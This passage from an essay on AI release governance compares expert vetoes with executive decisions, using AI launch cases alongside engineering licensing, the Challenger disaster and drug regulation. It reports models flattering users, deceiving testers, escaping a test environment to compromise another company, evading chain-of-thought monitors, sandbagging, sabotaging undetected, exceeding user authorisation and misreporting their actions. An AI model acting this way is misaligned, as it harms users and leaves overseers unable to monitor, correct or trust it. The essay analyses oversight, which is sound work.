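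Nobody has reported a catastrophe of the kind these tests were for, which weakly supports the executives' decision. But the safety team's complaint was about the time it had, and the right to set a minimum testing period would have solved that problem without giving the team control of the release.

### The update that felt wrong

OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025, overriding a warning from its testers. Users soon noticed that the chatbot had begun to flatter them. It praised bad ideas, encouraged anger and supported impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

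OpenAI had changed how it trained the model, including by starting to reward answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. It thought this had weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check. Before the launch, the update did well in automated tests and in a trial with a small share of users, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for flattery. It launched the update because of the favourable results, despite the testers' concerns, and later described this decision as "the wrong call".

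The good result in the user trial was consistent with the testers' unease. People tend to like a chatbot that has become more helpful, but they also tend to like one that has begun to flatter them, so a good result was likely in either case. OpenAI could learn little from the trial about which had happened, and the testers' unease was the only evidence that bore on the question.

Even a vague warning can justify a delay. Suppose 5% of updates have a serious fault that the standard tests miss, and testers feel uneasy about 60% of the faulty updates and 10% of the sound ones. If they report unease about an update, the chance that it has a serious fault rises from 5% to 24%. Waiting a week to investigate is then worthwhile if a faulty release would do more than about four times as much harm as the delay, compared with 20 times without the report.

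This is the best public example in favor of trusting expert judgment over the evidence executives usually rely on. Like the nurses in Kahneman and Klein's article, the testers noticed a problem before they could explain it. But the example provides little evidence of how well they would judge a rare catastrophe.

OpenAI doesn't name the person who approved the update in its account. The company says it will now let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch, even if those concerns rest on testers' impressions and the user trials look good.

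### Caution before the evidence was clear

Anthropic's staff couldn't tell whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold at which a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. In one trial, plans produced by people using the model scored about 2.5 times as high as those by people with only the internet. Anthropic released the model on 22 May 2025 with the stronger safeguards required for models that cross the threshold, including filters on dangerous questions and more than 100 security controls. It explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it hadn't established that the safeguards were necessary but could no longer rule it out.

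Under Anthropic's policy at the time, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, then Jared Kaplan, made such decisions. No public account describes a disagreement between them and the staff. Agreement was also easier because they could release the model with filters. If the filters proved unnecessary, they would annoy some biologists, which is a smaller harm than withholding a safe model from every customer.

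The system card for Opus 4 also contains a rare example of published advice from an outside expert against a release. Apollo Research tested an early version and advised Anthropic not to deploy it, even internally, because it found that the model deceived people so often. Anthropic said its own staff had seen similar behaviour and were already working on it, and it released a later version after more training. The experts had influence without a veto, partly because they gave their advice while Anthropic could still change the model.

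In July 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the company's first open-weight model in years, a week before its planned launch, because the company needed time for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. It was the second postponement, according to PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* (2025). Altman didn't say whether he or his staff first proposed the delay. OpenAI's staff then trained a copy of the model to be as dangerous as they could make it, to see what a skilled attacker might achieve with the published weights. The company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the copy didn't reach the High threshold, and OpenAI released the model in August.

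In 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to partners, although its own policy did not require it to. This counts against the idea that executives always push for launch, and also against replacing judgment with a fixed rule, since a company that only followed its thresholds could have put the model on sale.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's executives were less careful with tests inside the company. Months before one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, two employees emailed top executives that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees told *The New York Times*, in a story republished by Business Standard, that no extra security followed.

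It isn't clear which executives replied. Staff said OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the daily security decisions and that Altman wasn't closely involved, according to a Chinese summary by 杨 (2026), *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*. A spokesperson said the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for them, but that it needs to improve faster.

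On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a combination of its models had escaped from a closed test environment and compromised at least one other company's systems. Not For Private Gain (2026) calls this the biggest test so far of the OpenAI nonprofit's power over safety, which it holds through the board's Safety and Security Committee. It traces the problem back a further two months, to models in training that had found ways to exploit their environment. If that is right, better monitoring might have revealed the danger earlier.

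OpenAI's own account supports the two employees. The company wrote in August that it had concentrated its monitoring on the models its staff used and on its largest training runs, which it considered the riskiest, and had not covered every run in which a model could use tools. It later tested the safeguards it had been using on its public products and concluded that they would have prevented the break-in. Marcus (2026), in *Pause OpenAI, now*, likewise thinks that good cybersecurity practice would probably have been enough to prevent it. A company's test of its own safeguards after the event isn't conclusive, but it suggests that the missing protection already existed.

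OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that the company had underestimated the model, and Constantin quotes his conclusion that with AI "you should expect the unexpected". This evidence is less favourable to expert control, because the same underestimate could easily have led to the same result if OpenAI had left the decision to Pachocki.

The two employees were pointing out that the company wasn't monitoring closely enough to find out what the model could do. They didn't need to predict its abilities better than he did to make that point. Monitoring is most useful when forecasts are wrong, so a bad forecast is a poor reason to go without it.

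The executives should have paid for monitoring even if they thought the employees were probably wrong and a break-in was unlikely. Suppose the tests cost $10 million and a break-in would cost the company $100 million in lost work and repairs. At OpenAI's figure of 20% extra, monitoring would have added $2 million. If it reliably prevented a break-in, it would be worth buying whenever the probability of one was above 2%.

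### Pausing Astra and then releasing it

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, its next model, but stressed that Astra had not taken part in the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development until it had the safeguards its framework required. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) said this may have been the first time a leading developer publicly slowed a model because of cyber risk.

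The delays were short. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release, and it restarted its largest training run on 28 August. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic thought its own safeguards made such a pause unnecessary. However, Anthropic announced a pause in new releases at the end of November.

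During the pause, OpenAI also gave its technical staff the power to stop training and test runs. When the monitoring system detects a likely breach of an important security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to stop the activity. This resembles an expert veto, but it applies to a run rather than a release, and the burden of proof is on whoever wants to continue.

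On 1 September, OpenAI rated Astra Critical and judged the model's safeguards sufficient. It released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra. Only a handful of partners were to have its most advanced cyber capabilities at first, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI hasn't published what the SAG recommended.

Many of the test results were encouraging. In simulations based on the Hugging Face incident, the older model Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56% of tests when it ran without the public product's safeguards, while Astra never did. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around the cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of the forbidden requests and Sol refused 59%.

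But Astra was harder to monitor. OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. When researchers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected.

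OpenAI reported about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour with Astra as with Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. Some of that drop could be because the monitors missed more. A model that misbehaves less often can still do more harm that nobody notices. For example, if the old model misbehaves 100 times and the monitors miss 10% of cases, 10 go unnoticed. If the new model misbehaves 50 times but the monitors miss 30% of cases, 15 go unnoticed.

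Experts outside OpenAI were alarmed. Marcus quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thought Astra could solve hard mathematics problems without writing out any reasoning, and the podcaster Rob Wiblin, who called the loss of monitoring "completely disastrous". On 28 September the UK's AI Security Institute reported that, in simulations it had run, Astra carried out unauthorised attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets it had described as real.

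OpenAI's testers had called Astra their most aligned model to date, but a government's testers found it worse than its predecessors in one important respect. The two groups tested different scenarios, so they could both be right. Anyone who wanted experts to decide on the release would have had to specify which experts. Jackson, whose commentary on the next Astra model appeared the day after the institute's report, thinks governments should decide.

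### Who cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

That next model was GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had planned to release it in October but confirmed its cancellation on 28 September. According to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), researchers raised concerns about the model during internal testing.

Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, gave the reasons. Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One measured whether it stayed within what users had authorised, and the other whether it honestly reported what it had done. According to Ray, Jain also said that the model went beyond its instructions without checking back. These faults are worse together, because a user can't correct an unauthorised action that the model conceals.

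Who formally decided that OpenAI would hold off on releasing the model isn't public. Jain explained the decision, and CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) attributes it to the company. Under the Preparedness Framework the decision was Altman's, and he may have followed the Safety Advisory Group's advice or left the matter to Jain. Alternatively, the model may have failed a test that nobody intended to waive. OpenAI already had an alignment evaluation that could block a model from internal use.

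The case would be good evidence for an expert veto if Jain could have stopped the release against Altman's wishes. If Altman instead made the decision on Jain's advice, it shows that the existing arrangement can work when the chief executive listens. OpenAI could settle the question by stating who had the final say.

OpenAI cancelled Astra 6.1 just before its annual developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic, according to Jackson (2026) in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*. Jackson also notes that investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models, which is evidence against the cancellation being a publicity stunt. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #195*, so the cancellation seems to have set the company back by weeks rather than a whole generation of models.

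A company still has the model after cancelling its release. OpenAI planned to build later versions on the same base model, and the Hugging Face break-in happened during internal testing. On the day it cancelled the release, OpenAI proposed safety documentation for training runs, which would cover dangers that arise before a decision about public release.

### Why eight cases settle so little

The table leaves aside models that governments ordered companies to withdraw.

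| Case | Who raised the concern | Who decided | Whose judgment the outcome favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Safety staff, about the time for tests | OpenAI's leaders set the date | Unclear; no known catastrophe, but rushed tests |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Expert testers | OpenAI; no name published | Experts |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Staff and Apollo Research | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, under the policy | Neither; they appear to have agreed |
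| OpenAI's open-weight model, July 2025 | Not public | Altman announced the delay | Neither; the later tests found no High capability |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Staff who tested it | Anthropic; no name published | Neither; the company went beyond its policy |
| Monitoring of tests at OpenAI, 2026 | Two employees | Executives; no names published | The two employees, but not senior technical staff |
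| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI's staff before release, outside experts after it | OpenAI; no name published | Unclear; expert groups disagree |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Researchers who tested it | Not public | Experts' tests, but perhaps also the executive who accepted them |

Technical staff or outside testers raised the concern in every case where the source is known. Executives therefore depend on people whose jobs they control being willing to bring them bad news. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. The three say the company punished them for speaking openly about safety, while OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*).

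Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to the Safety and Security Committee, the SAG and another advisory body that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. In the letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they asked for clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Outsiders can't tell whose account of the dismissals is right, but the rules would help either way, because an employee who doesn't know what is allowed may keep quiet about a real danger.

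The eight cases are also nearly useless for comparing the two arrangements because, as far as anyone outside knows, executives had the final say in all of them. They show executives overruling experts, agreeing with them and perhaps deferring to them, but none shows what happens when experts make the decision. An expert panel might have stopped the flattering update and monitored the tests. It might also have held back several useful models for no good reason, and nobody can count the mistakes it would have made.

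The eight decisions in this section are too few to show whether experts or executives decide better, even if the comparison were fair. If expert control led to good decisions 80% of the time and executive control 65%, a researcher would need about 135 decisions under each arrangement to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Six of the eight also come from one company, and leaks and company announcements determined which decisions became public.

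It is also hard to say which decisions were good. GPT-6.1 Astra might have caused serious harm or only minor annoyance to some programmers, and nobody will find out because OpenAI held it back. A bad release can produce evidence against the people who approved it, as the flattering update did within days, while a needless delay rarely does. The public record therefore makes caution look wiser than it may have been.

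## Engineering licences and the duty to put public safety first

For more than a century, some American engineers have held something close to a veto over projects. The owner of a planned bridge decides whether to build it and how much to spend, but a licensed engineer has to approve the design, and must refuse if it falls short of accepted standards.

### How an engineer gets a licence and loses it

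Each US state licenses engineers under its own law. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), to which all the state licensing boards belong, offers them a template. Under NCEES's *Model Law* (2023), an applicant needs:

- an engineering degree from an accredited programme, or an equivalent education
- passes in two national examinations, one on the fundamentals of engineering and one on professional practice in a particular field
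- four years of increasingly responsible engineering work, or less with a higher degree
- a good reputation and five references

NCEES's *Squared* (2026) reports that only 61% of first-time candidates passed the structural version of the civil engineering practice exam in the year to September 2025. States counted about 538,000 engineers licensed in the state where they lived.

A licensed engineer has a personal seal with their name and licence number. Under NCEES's *Model Rules* (2022), an engineer who seals, signs and dates a final drawing or calculation certifies that they did the work or were in responsible charge of it, which means "direct control and personal supervision". The engineer must have contributed to the work before it was complete, reviewed the final version, and had the authority to change it. These conditions are meant to prevent companies from having engineers approve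 work they did not control. By this standard, a tester who approved GPT-4o after a week's work, with no power to ask for a second week, would not have been in responsible charge.

A licensing board can fine engineers, or suspend or revoke their licences, for negligence, incompetence, dishonesty or working outside their field. Sealing work that somebody else supervised is also an offence. Anyone can file a complaint. The engineer gets at least 30 days' notice of a hearing, can cross-examine witnesses, and can appeal to a court. Governors appoint most board members, so an employer can dismiss an engineer but can't revoke the licence.

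Executives don't need a licence to run an engineering firm. NCEES's *Manual of Policy and Position Statements* (2025) opposes any rule requiring owners and officers to have one, as long as licensed engineers are in responsible charge of the services the firm sells.

### A duty that outranks the employer

The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), an association of licensed engineers, has a *Code of Ethics for Engineers* whose first rule is to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". Under the code, engineers whose judgment is overruled in circumstances that endanger life or property must notify their employer or client and "such other authority as may be appropriate". If an employer insists on plans that don't meet engineering standards, the engineers must refuse to seal them, notify the proper authorities and withdraw from the project.

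NSPE can enforce its code only against members, but the *Model Rules* contain a similar duty to notify. In states that adopt it, the duty applies to every licensed engineer, and those who fail to notify can lose their licences.

These duties strengthen an engineer's position against an employer. A manager can overrule an ordinary employee who objects to a plan, but a licensed engineer can reply that the law forbids signing it. Firing the engineer won't by itself get the plans sealed, because under the *Model Rules* a successor has to redo the professional work before taking responsibility for it, and would be risking a licence too. Confidentiality is also less of an obstacle, because NSPE's code allows engineers to disclose an employer's information when the law or the code requires it.

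The protection has limits. An engineer can notify the authorities but can't make them act, and the code doesn't specify which authority is appropriate. A licence also doesn't guarantee the engineer's job, which depends on separate whistleblower laws. Most importantly, refusing to seal a plan stops a project only if someone outside the company, such as a building department, requires the seal.

### Why most company engineers have no licence

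Most manufactured products don't need an engineer's seal. In the 1940s, manufacturers campaigned for state laws exempting their engineers from licensing, according to NSPE's *Report of the Future of Professional Engineering Task Force* (2018). They argued that the public didn't need engineers to be licensed if the company took responsibility for their work and was liable for their negligence. Some states don't have this industrial exemption, while others let unlicensed staff do any kind of engineering within the exempt industries. The exemption is one reason only about 15–20% of graduate engineers get a licence.

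The dispute over the exemption closely resembles the one over AI releases. The exemption's defenders want the company to bear the risk, since a corporation can absorb the liabilities of a large market better than one engineer or a design team can. Its critics think engineers who depend entirely on an employer can't exercise independent judgment. NSPE's *Licensure Exemptions* (2023) calls for an end to such exemptions, so that someone in the chain of decisions has both technical expertise and an overriding duty to safety. NSPE's members would gain status and work from this change. The mechanical engineers' society ASME (2014) supported the exemption, but said it would reconsider if states made it easier for engineers to use a licence across state lines.

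Industry lobbying defeated attempts to narrow or abolish the exemption in Louisiana in 1993 and Texas in 2003. The NSPE task force suggested a compromise in which licensed employees would supervise design changes, the law would limit their personal liability, and the company would stay liable for its managers' orders. Experts would then have the power to refuse approval without bearing full liability for the product.

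### The night before the Challenger launch

On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, learned that the launch site would be far below freezing overnight. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in the boosters, and cold rubber is stiffer and slower to close a gap. One engineer, Roger Boisjoly, compared sealing a joint with cold rubber to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. On the coldest earlier flight, when the O-rings were at 53°F, soot had blown past the first seal.

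The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* describes a teleconference that evening in which Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, Robert Lund, presented to NASA the engineers' recommendation not to launch below 53°F. George Hardy, a NASA manager, said he was appalled by the recommendation but wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice, so in practice Thiokol had a veto.

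Thiokol's staff asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about 30. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued against the launch again, and by Boisjoly's account no engineer spoke in favour of launching. Jerry Mason, the senior manager present, said it was time for a management decision. He asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Lund and three other managers then reversed the recommendation. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the new recommendation, so a vice-president signed it. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off the next morning, killing all seven people on board.

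Lund later explained that Thiokol normally had to show that its boosters were ready to fly. That evening its staff tried to prove that the boosters would fail, and couldn't. This change in the burden of proof could have decided the matter by itself. If the engineers had thought there was a 20% chance of disaster, that would have been enough to stop the launch under the usual rule, but not under the one applied that evening.

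The engineers could also have made a stronger case. NASA's staff pointed out that soot had passed a seal on a flight at 75°F, which seemed to show that temperature didn't matter. Investigators later compared all 24 earlier flights and found heat damage to the O-rings on all four of the coldest, but on only three of the other 20. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage was about 1 in 300. Experts can be right about a danger and still argue their case badly, which is a reason to let them refuse approval without having to win the argument.

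The duty to notify would have mattered most after the managers reversed the recommendation. The senior NASA officials responsible for the launch never heard about the engineers' objections, and the Rogers Commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts. Boisjoly testified that he respected management's right to take an engineer's advice and then decide, and that he saw no point in doing more. Under NSPE's code, the engineers' duty to tell someone else began when management overruled them. Robert Ebeling, who had raised the alarm that afternoon, said ten years later that he should have done more, according to the Online Ethics Center. But he and his colleagues worked for a manufacturer, and industrial exemptions generally let such engineers work without a licence, and so without a licensee's legal duty to notify others when a manager overrules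 them.

### Did managers overrule engineers, or did everyone get used to the damage?

*Power to Explore*, a history of the NASA centre that managed the boosters, notes that the Rogers Commission's interpretation has dominated discussion of the Challenger accident. The sociologist Diane Vaughan disagreed with that interpretation in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, which is discussed in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. She thought the story of managers overruling engineers focused too much on the evening before the launch and not enough on the preceding years.

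Vaughan called what happened in those years the "normalization of deviance". Shuttles came back with O-ring damage that the design did not allow for. Each time, engineers and managers studied the damage together, found a reason to think it tolerable, and approved another flight, until damage that would have alarmed them at the start became normal. On her account, the managers in the teleconference broke no rules. They asked for the kind of data that engineers at NASA and Thiokol always demanded from each other, and the case against launching didn't meet that standard.

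Much of the commission's own evidence fits her explanation. From 1982, NASA listed the O-rings as parts that had no backup and whose failure could destroy the shuttle. In 1985 it formally restricted launches because of them, but the manager of the booster project waived the restriction for six flights in a row. Even Boisjoly had been comfortable with flying at normal temperatures.

As with the early chatbot launches, the lack of a disaster up to then was weak evidence of safety. If every flight had a 3% chance of disaster, the chance of completing 24 flights without one would still be 48% (0.97²⁴ ≈ 0.48).

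Vaughan's explanation better accounts for why the shuttle was still flying with a known fault. The commission's explanation better accounts for why it launched that morning after engineers had advised against it. A licence would have helped much more with the launch decision. In the earlier years nobody had overruled the engineers, so they had nothing to report, and licensed engineers could have grown used to the damage just as easily. AI developers face the same danger if they release model after model with an unfixed weakness, such as filters that users can get around. Testers and executives may both come to accept it. Outside reviewers, who haven't already approved it several times, are more likely to question it.

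### The attempt to license software engineers

Texas tried to extend licensing to software in 1998, when its engineering board recognised software engineering as a distinct discipline. There was no national examination in the subject, so the first applicants had to qualify through long experience.

The Association for Computing Machinery, a large society of computing professionals, opposed licensing in 1999 as premature and unlikely to make software more reliable. If nobody knew how to test whether a person could write safe software, a licence would give the public false confidence. Critics also complained that the fundamentals exam covered subjects such as thermodynamics, which few programmers used.

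Supporters later developed a national practice exam, which NCEES first offered in 2013. Only 81 people took it in its first five sittings, and NCEES dropped it after April 2019. NCEES's current statistics list no software exam. The nearest equivalent, in computer engineering, had 26 of the almost 30,000 candidates for practice exams across all fields in 2024–25.

The low turnout shows that few people wanted the licence, but it doesn't show that the exam was a poor test. Most programmers worked for companies that didn't need licensed staff, and no official or customer required a seal on code, so programmers had little reason to spend years qualifying. A licence for AI specialists would probably fail in the same way unless a law or a major customer required a licensed person to approve models.

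### Should AI developers or safety assessors need a licence?

The law professor Chinmayi Sharma proposed in *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2024) that AI engineers should need a licence to build commercial products and that the profession should write its own technical standards. The NSPE task force wanted professional engineers to be responsible for software that automates engineering work, including limited uses of AI. In May 2023 Sam Altman suggested to the US Senate that a government agency license the most powerful models. Such a licence would regulate companies without giving their employees the independence of a licensed engineer.

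A narrower scheme would license only the people who assess a model's safety. A developer would need a licensed assessor's seal on its safety case before releasing a model, but executives would still decide whether and when to launch. Aviation regulators already delegate some approvals to engineers who work for manufacturers.

Licensing would mainly make assessors more independent. An assessor who approved a dangerous model under pressure would risk their career, and a board outside the company would judge the case. Licensing could also create a common standard, so that "low risk" meant the same at every developer. The rules might specify, for example, how many dangerous questions testers must ask or how to count borderline answers. A refusal would also be harder to get around. When McDonald refused to sign, Thiokol got a manager to sign instead, but a developer would have to find another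 licensed assessor who had supervised the tests.

A developer might still go from one assessor to another until one approved its model. If each assessor independently had a 20% chance of wrongly approving a particular dangerous model, a company that could ask up to five would have a 67% chance of getting approval (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67). The scheme would therefore need to require assessors to report every refusal to the licensing board, much as NSPE's code requires engineers who withdraw from a project to notify the authorities.

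The most serious objection is that AI safety has no agreed body of practice to examine. A structural engineer can check a beam against a building code, which already reflects other people's judgment about how much risk is acceptable. NSPE's code requires engineers to approve only documents that conform to "applicable standards", but few such standards exist for the catastrophic risks of AI. A licensed assessor would therefore have to decide how much danger the public should accept, and supporters of executive control object to any expert making that decision. An exam could test whether someone can design a fair trial or interpret a small sample, but not whether they can predict rare disasters, because even experienced specialists get too little feedback to show that skill.

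Licensing exams also change slowly. NCEES was already developing a plumbing exam for mechanical engineers in 2025 but doesn't plan to offer it until October 2028. If an AI exam took that long to develop, the methods it tested could be obsolete before anyone took it.

Licensing could also favour one school of thought. Researchers disagree about whether AI could escape human control and whether monitoring a model's written reasoning is an adequate safeguard. The first examiners could treat their own views as the correct answers and keep out people who disagreed. Public members might not prevent this, since they hold only about one in six of the filled seats on the existing engineering and surveying boards. A profession can also confuse its own interests with public safety. NSPE's code used to ban competitive bidding, and the society argued in court that price competition would lead to dangerous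 work. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978 and held that the ban broke antitrust law.

A licence could avoid some of these problems if it covered only test methods, security and conflicts of interest, and left the acceptable level of risk to a legislature. Assessors would then need to agree on how to measure a danger, but not on how worried to be about it. Even this narrower licence makes more sense for assessors than for everyone who develops AI, because an assessor's seal on a safety case has a clear purpose, and most developers never decide whether to release a model.

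### A right to warn and a duty to warn

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for a different kind of protection in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them signed anonymously. They wanted AI companies to make four promises:

- not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks
- to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation
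- to support a culture of open criticism
- not to retaliate against employees who go public after other channels have failed

The letter argued that ordinary whistleblower protections weren't enough, because they focus on illegal conduct and many AI risks were not yet regulated.

Their proposals had practical advantages over a licence because they could protect every employee at once, including security staff and junior researchers, and nobody would have to write an exam or define expertise. But the signatories were asking companies for promises, which a company could break or interpret narrowly, whereas a state board enforces an engineer's duties even if the employer objects.

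A right to warn also leaves each employee to decide whether to speak up, and colleagues may see anyone who does as disloyal. An engineer with a duty to warn can say that the rules required it. But a duty may also lead cautious people to report every disagreement to protect themselves, and serious warnings could get lost.

Under the letter's proposals, the two OpenAI employees who warned executives about poor monitoring in 2026 could have taken their concern anonymously to the board or a regulator. An engineer's duty would have required them to tell an outside authority once the executives had overruled them, if they thought the danger was serious enough. Neither rule would have let them stop the tests, because a company doesn't need anyone's seal to run a model on its own computers.

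## Expert sign-off and expert advice in medicines, aviation and banking

Unlike AI developers, drug manufacturers in the European Union need an expert's signature before they can sell their product. US drug regulators ask experts to vote on new medicines but can overrule them. Boeing employs many of the people who approve its aircraft on the government's behalf, and banks employ officers to challenge the risks the banks take. All four arrangements separate expert judgment from business decisions, but their results have been very different.

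### A signature for every batch of medicine

*Directive 2001/83/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001) requires a medicine manufacturer to have the services of at least one Qualified Person, an expert who certifies each batch before it goes on sale. The manufacturer chooses this person, but the law sets the qualifications, which include a degree in pharmacy, chemistry or a related subject, and normally at least two years' practical experience with a licensed manufacturer. The Qualified Person records every certification in a register that inspectors can examine.

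According to GMP Publishing's *What are the responsibilities of the Qualified Person*, each batch must comply with national law, good manufacturing practice and the medicine's marketing authorisation, which is the regulator's permission to sell it. If the authorisation requires tablets to contain between 95% and 105% of the stated dose and a batch tests at 92%, the Qualified Person must refuse it. They don't have to consider how much patients need the medicine or what the refusal will cost. The regulator already weighed the drug's benefits against its dangers when approving it.

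An expert veto suits the release of medicine batches because the expert checks each batch against a written specification, while someone else decides how much risk is acceptable. A mistaken refusal usually does limited harm, since the manufacturer can make another batch.

One person can't watch every step of production, so the European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015), the official guidance on certification, lets Qualified Persons rely on colleagues for much of the work. *The new Annex 16 is coming into Force* counts 21 responsibilities they can leave to colleagues, including checks on starting materials. The Qualified Person must still have "on-going assurance that this reliance is well founded". Someone signing off an AI model could likewise rely on separate biology and cybersecurity teams, but would need to know how those teams reached their results.

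The directive requires EU countries to enforce these duties through administrative measures or a professional code of conduct. Authorities may suspend a Qualified Person as soon as disciplinary proceedings begin. The article on enforcement sets no fines or prison terms, so any further personal liability depends on national law. As with a licensed engineer, dismissing a Qualified Person who refuses to approve a batch doesn't get it approved, because the replacement risks suspension too.

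A new AI model has no specification equivalent to that of a drug batch, so releasing one is more like approving a new drug than selling another batch of an old one. Updates to a model already on sale are more like batches, and a signatory could check them against a written list of unacceptable behaviour. But the signatory would probably have had no grounds to refuse the GPT-4o update that made OpenAI's model flatter users, because the testers had only a feeling that something was wrong.

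### Votes that the drug regulator can reject

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new medicines. For some decisions it first convenes an advisory committee of outside experts, often with patient and consumer representatives. The members usually vote, almost always in public, and the agency may disregard the result.

Two studies compared the votes of FDA advisory committees with what the agency did. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) covered drugs, devices and other medical products. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) covered only drugs.

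| | Zhang and colleagues | Daval and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2008–2015 | 2010–2021 |
| Sample | 376 meetings with votes | 409 meetings, of which 298 had votes that could be compared with an FDA action |
| How often the FDA departed from the vote | 22% | 12% |
| Direction | In 75% of departures, the FDA was more restrictive than the committee | In 20 of 25 departures on new drugs, the FDA approved a drug the committee had voted against |

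Timing explains much of the apparent disagreement between the studies about whether the FDA is more cautious than its advisers. Zhang and colleagues followed decisions for a year after the vote. In Daval and colleagues' data, the FDA had by the one-year mark approved 85% of the new drugs with a positive vote and 12% of those with a negative one. By November 2022, the figures had risen to 97% and 33%. Among drugs that the FDA eventually approved, the median wait was 74 days after a positive vote and 700 days after a negative one.

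New evidence may have arrived during those 700 days, so a late approval doesn't necessarily mean that the agency overruled its advisers. But the agency seldom asked them to look at the new evidence. The advisers were evidently willing to change their minds, since six of the eight drugs that a committee voted on twice went from a negative vote to a positive one.

The agency behaved differently with products already on the market. RAPS's *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* reports that Zhang's team examined 27 meetings about safety measures, such as new warnings. The FDA departed from the committee's advice in 13 cases, and in 12 of them it did less than the committee wanted. It therefore tended to leave things as they were, since it was slow both to approve some new products its advisers supported and to act against existing products that worried them. If an AI company with a set launch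 date left things as they were, it would release the model.

### Does the agency follow the advice or merely agree with it?

A high rate of agreement doesn't prove that the advisers had much influence. If the agency and a committee each independently reached the right answer 94% of the time, they would agree in about 89% of cases (0.94² + 0.06² ≈ 0.89). Daval and colleagues also suggest that the FDA may organise committees in a way that favours the decision it already wants.

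The FDA can influence the advice it receives. It chooses when to ask for advice, and it held 50 drug advisory committee meetings in 2012 but only 18 in 2021. It also has some say in who votes. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* (Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that temporary members cast about half the votes at 88 meetings. These members can bring expertise that a particular drug requires, but choosing them also gives the agency some control over the result.

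The wording of the question matters too. *Difficulty With Binary Voting Among FDA Oncology Advisory Committee Members* examined transcripts in which advisers on cancer drugs said they struggled to give a yes-or-no answer. In two cases, the FDA asked whether it should delay approving a drug until trial results were available. The advisers voted to delay, but the FDA approved both drugs without waiting. An AI company that asked its safety group only "Is this model below the threshold?" could get a clear answer that left out the group's main concern.

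### The vote against aducanumab

In March 2019 Biogen stopped two large trials of aducanumab, its drug for Alzheimer's disease, because an early analysis suggested they would fail. After analysing more data, it reported that patients on the high dose had declined somewhat more slowly in one trial, though the other trial showed no benefit.

In November 2020 the FDA asked its committee whether it could reasonably treat the favourable trial as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain, and nobody voted yes.

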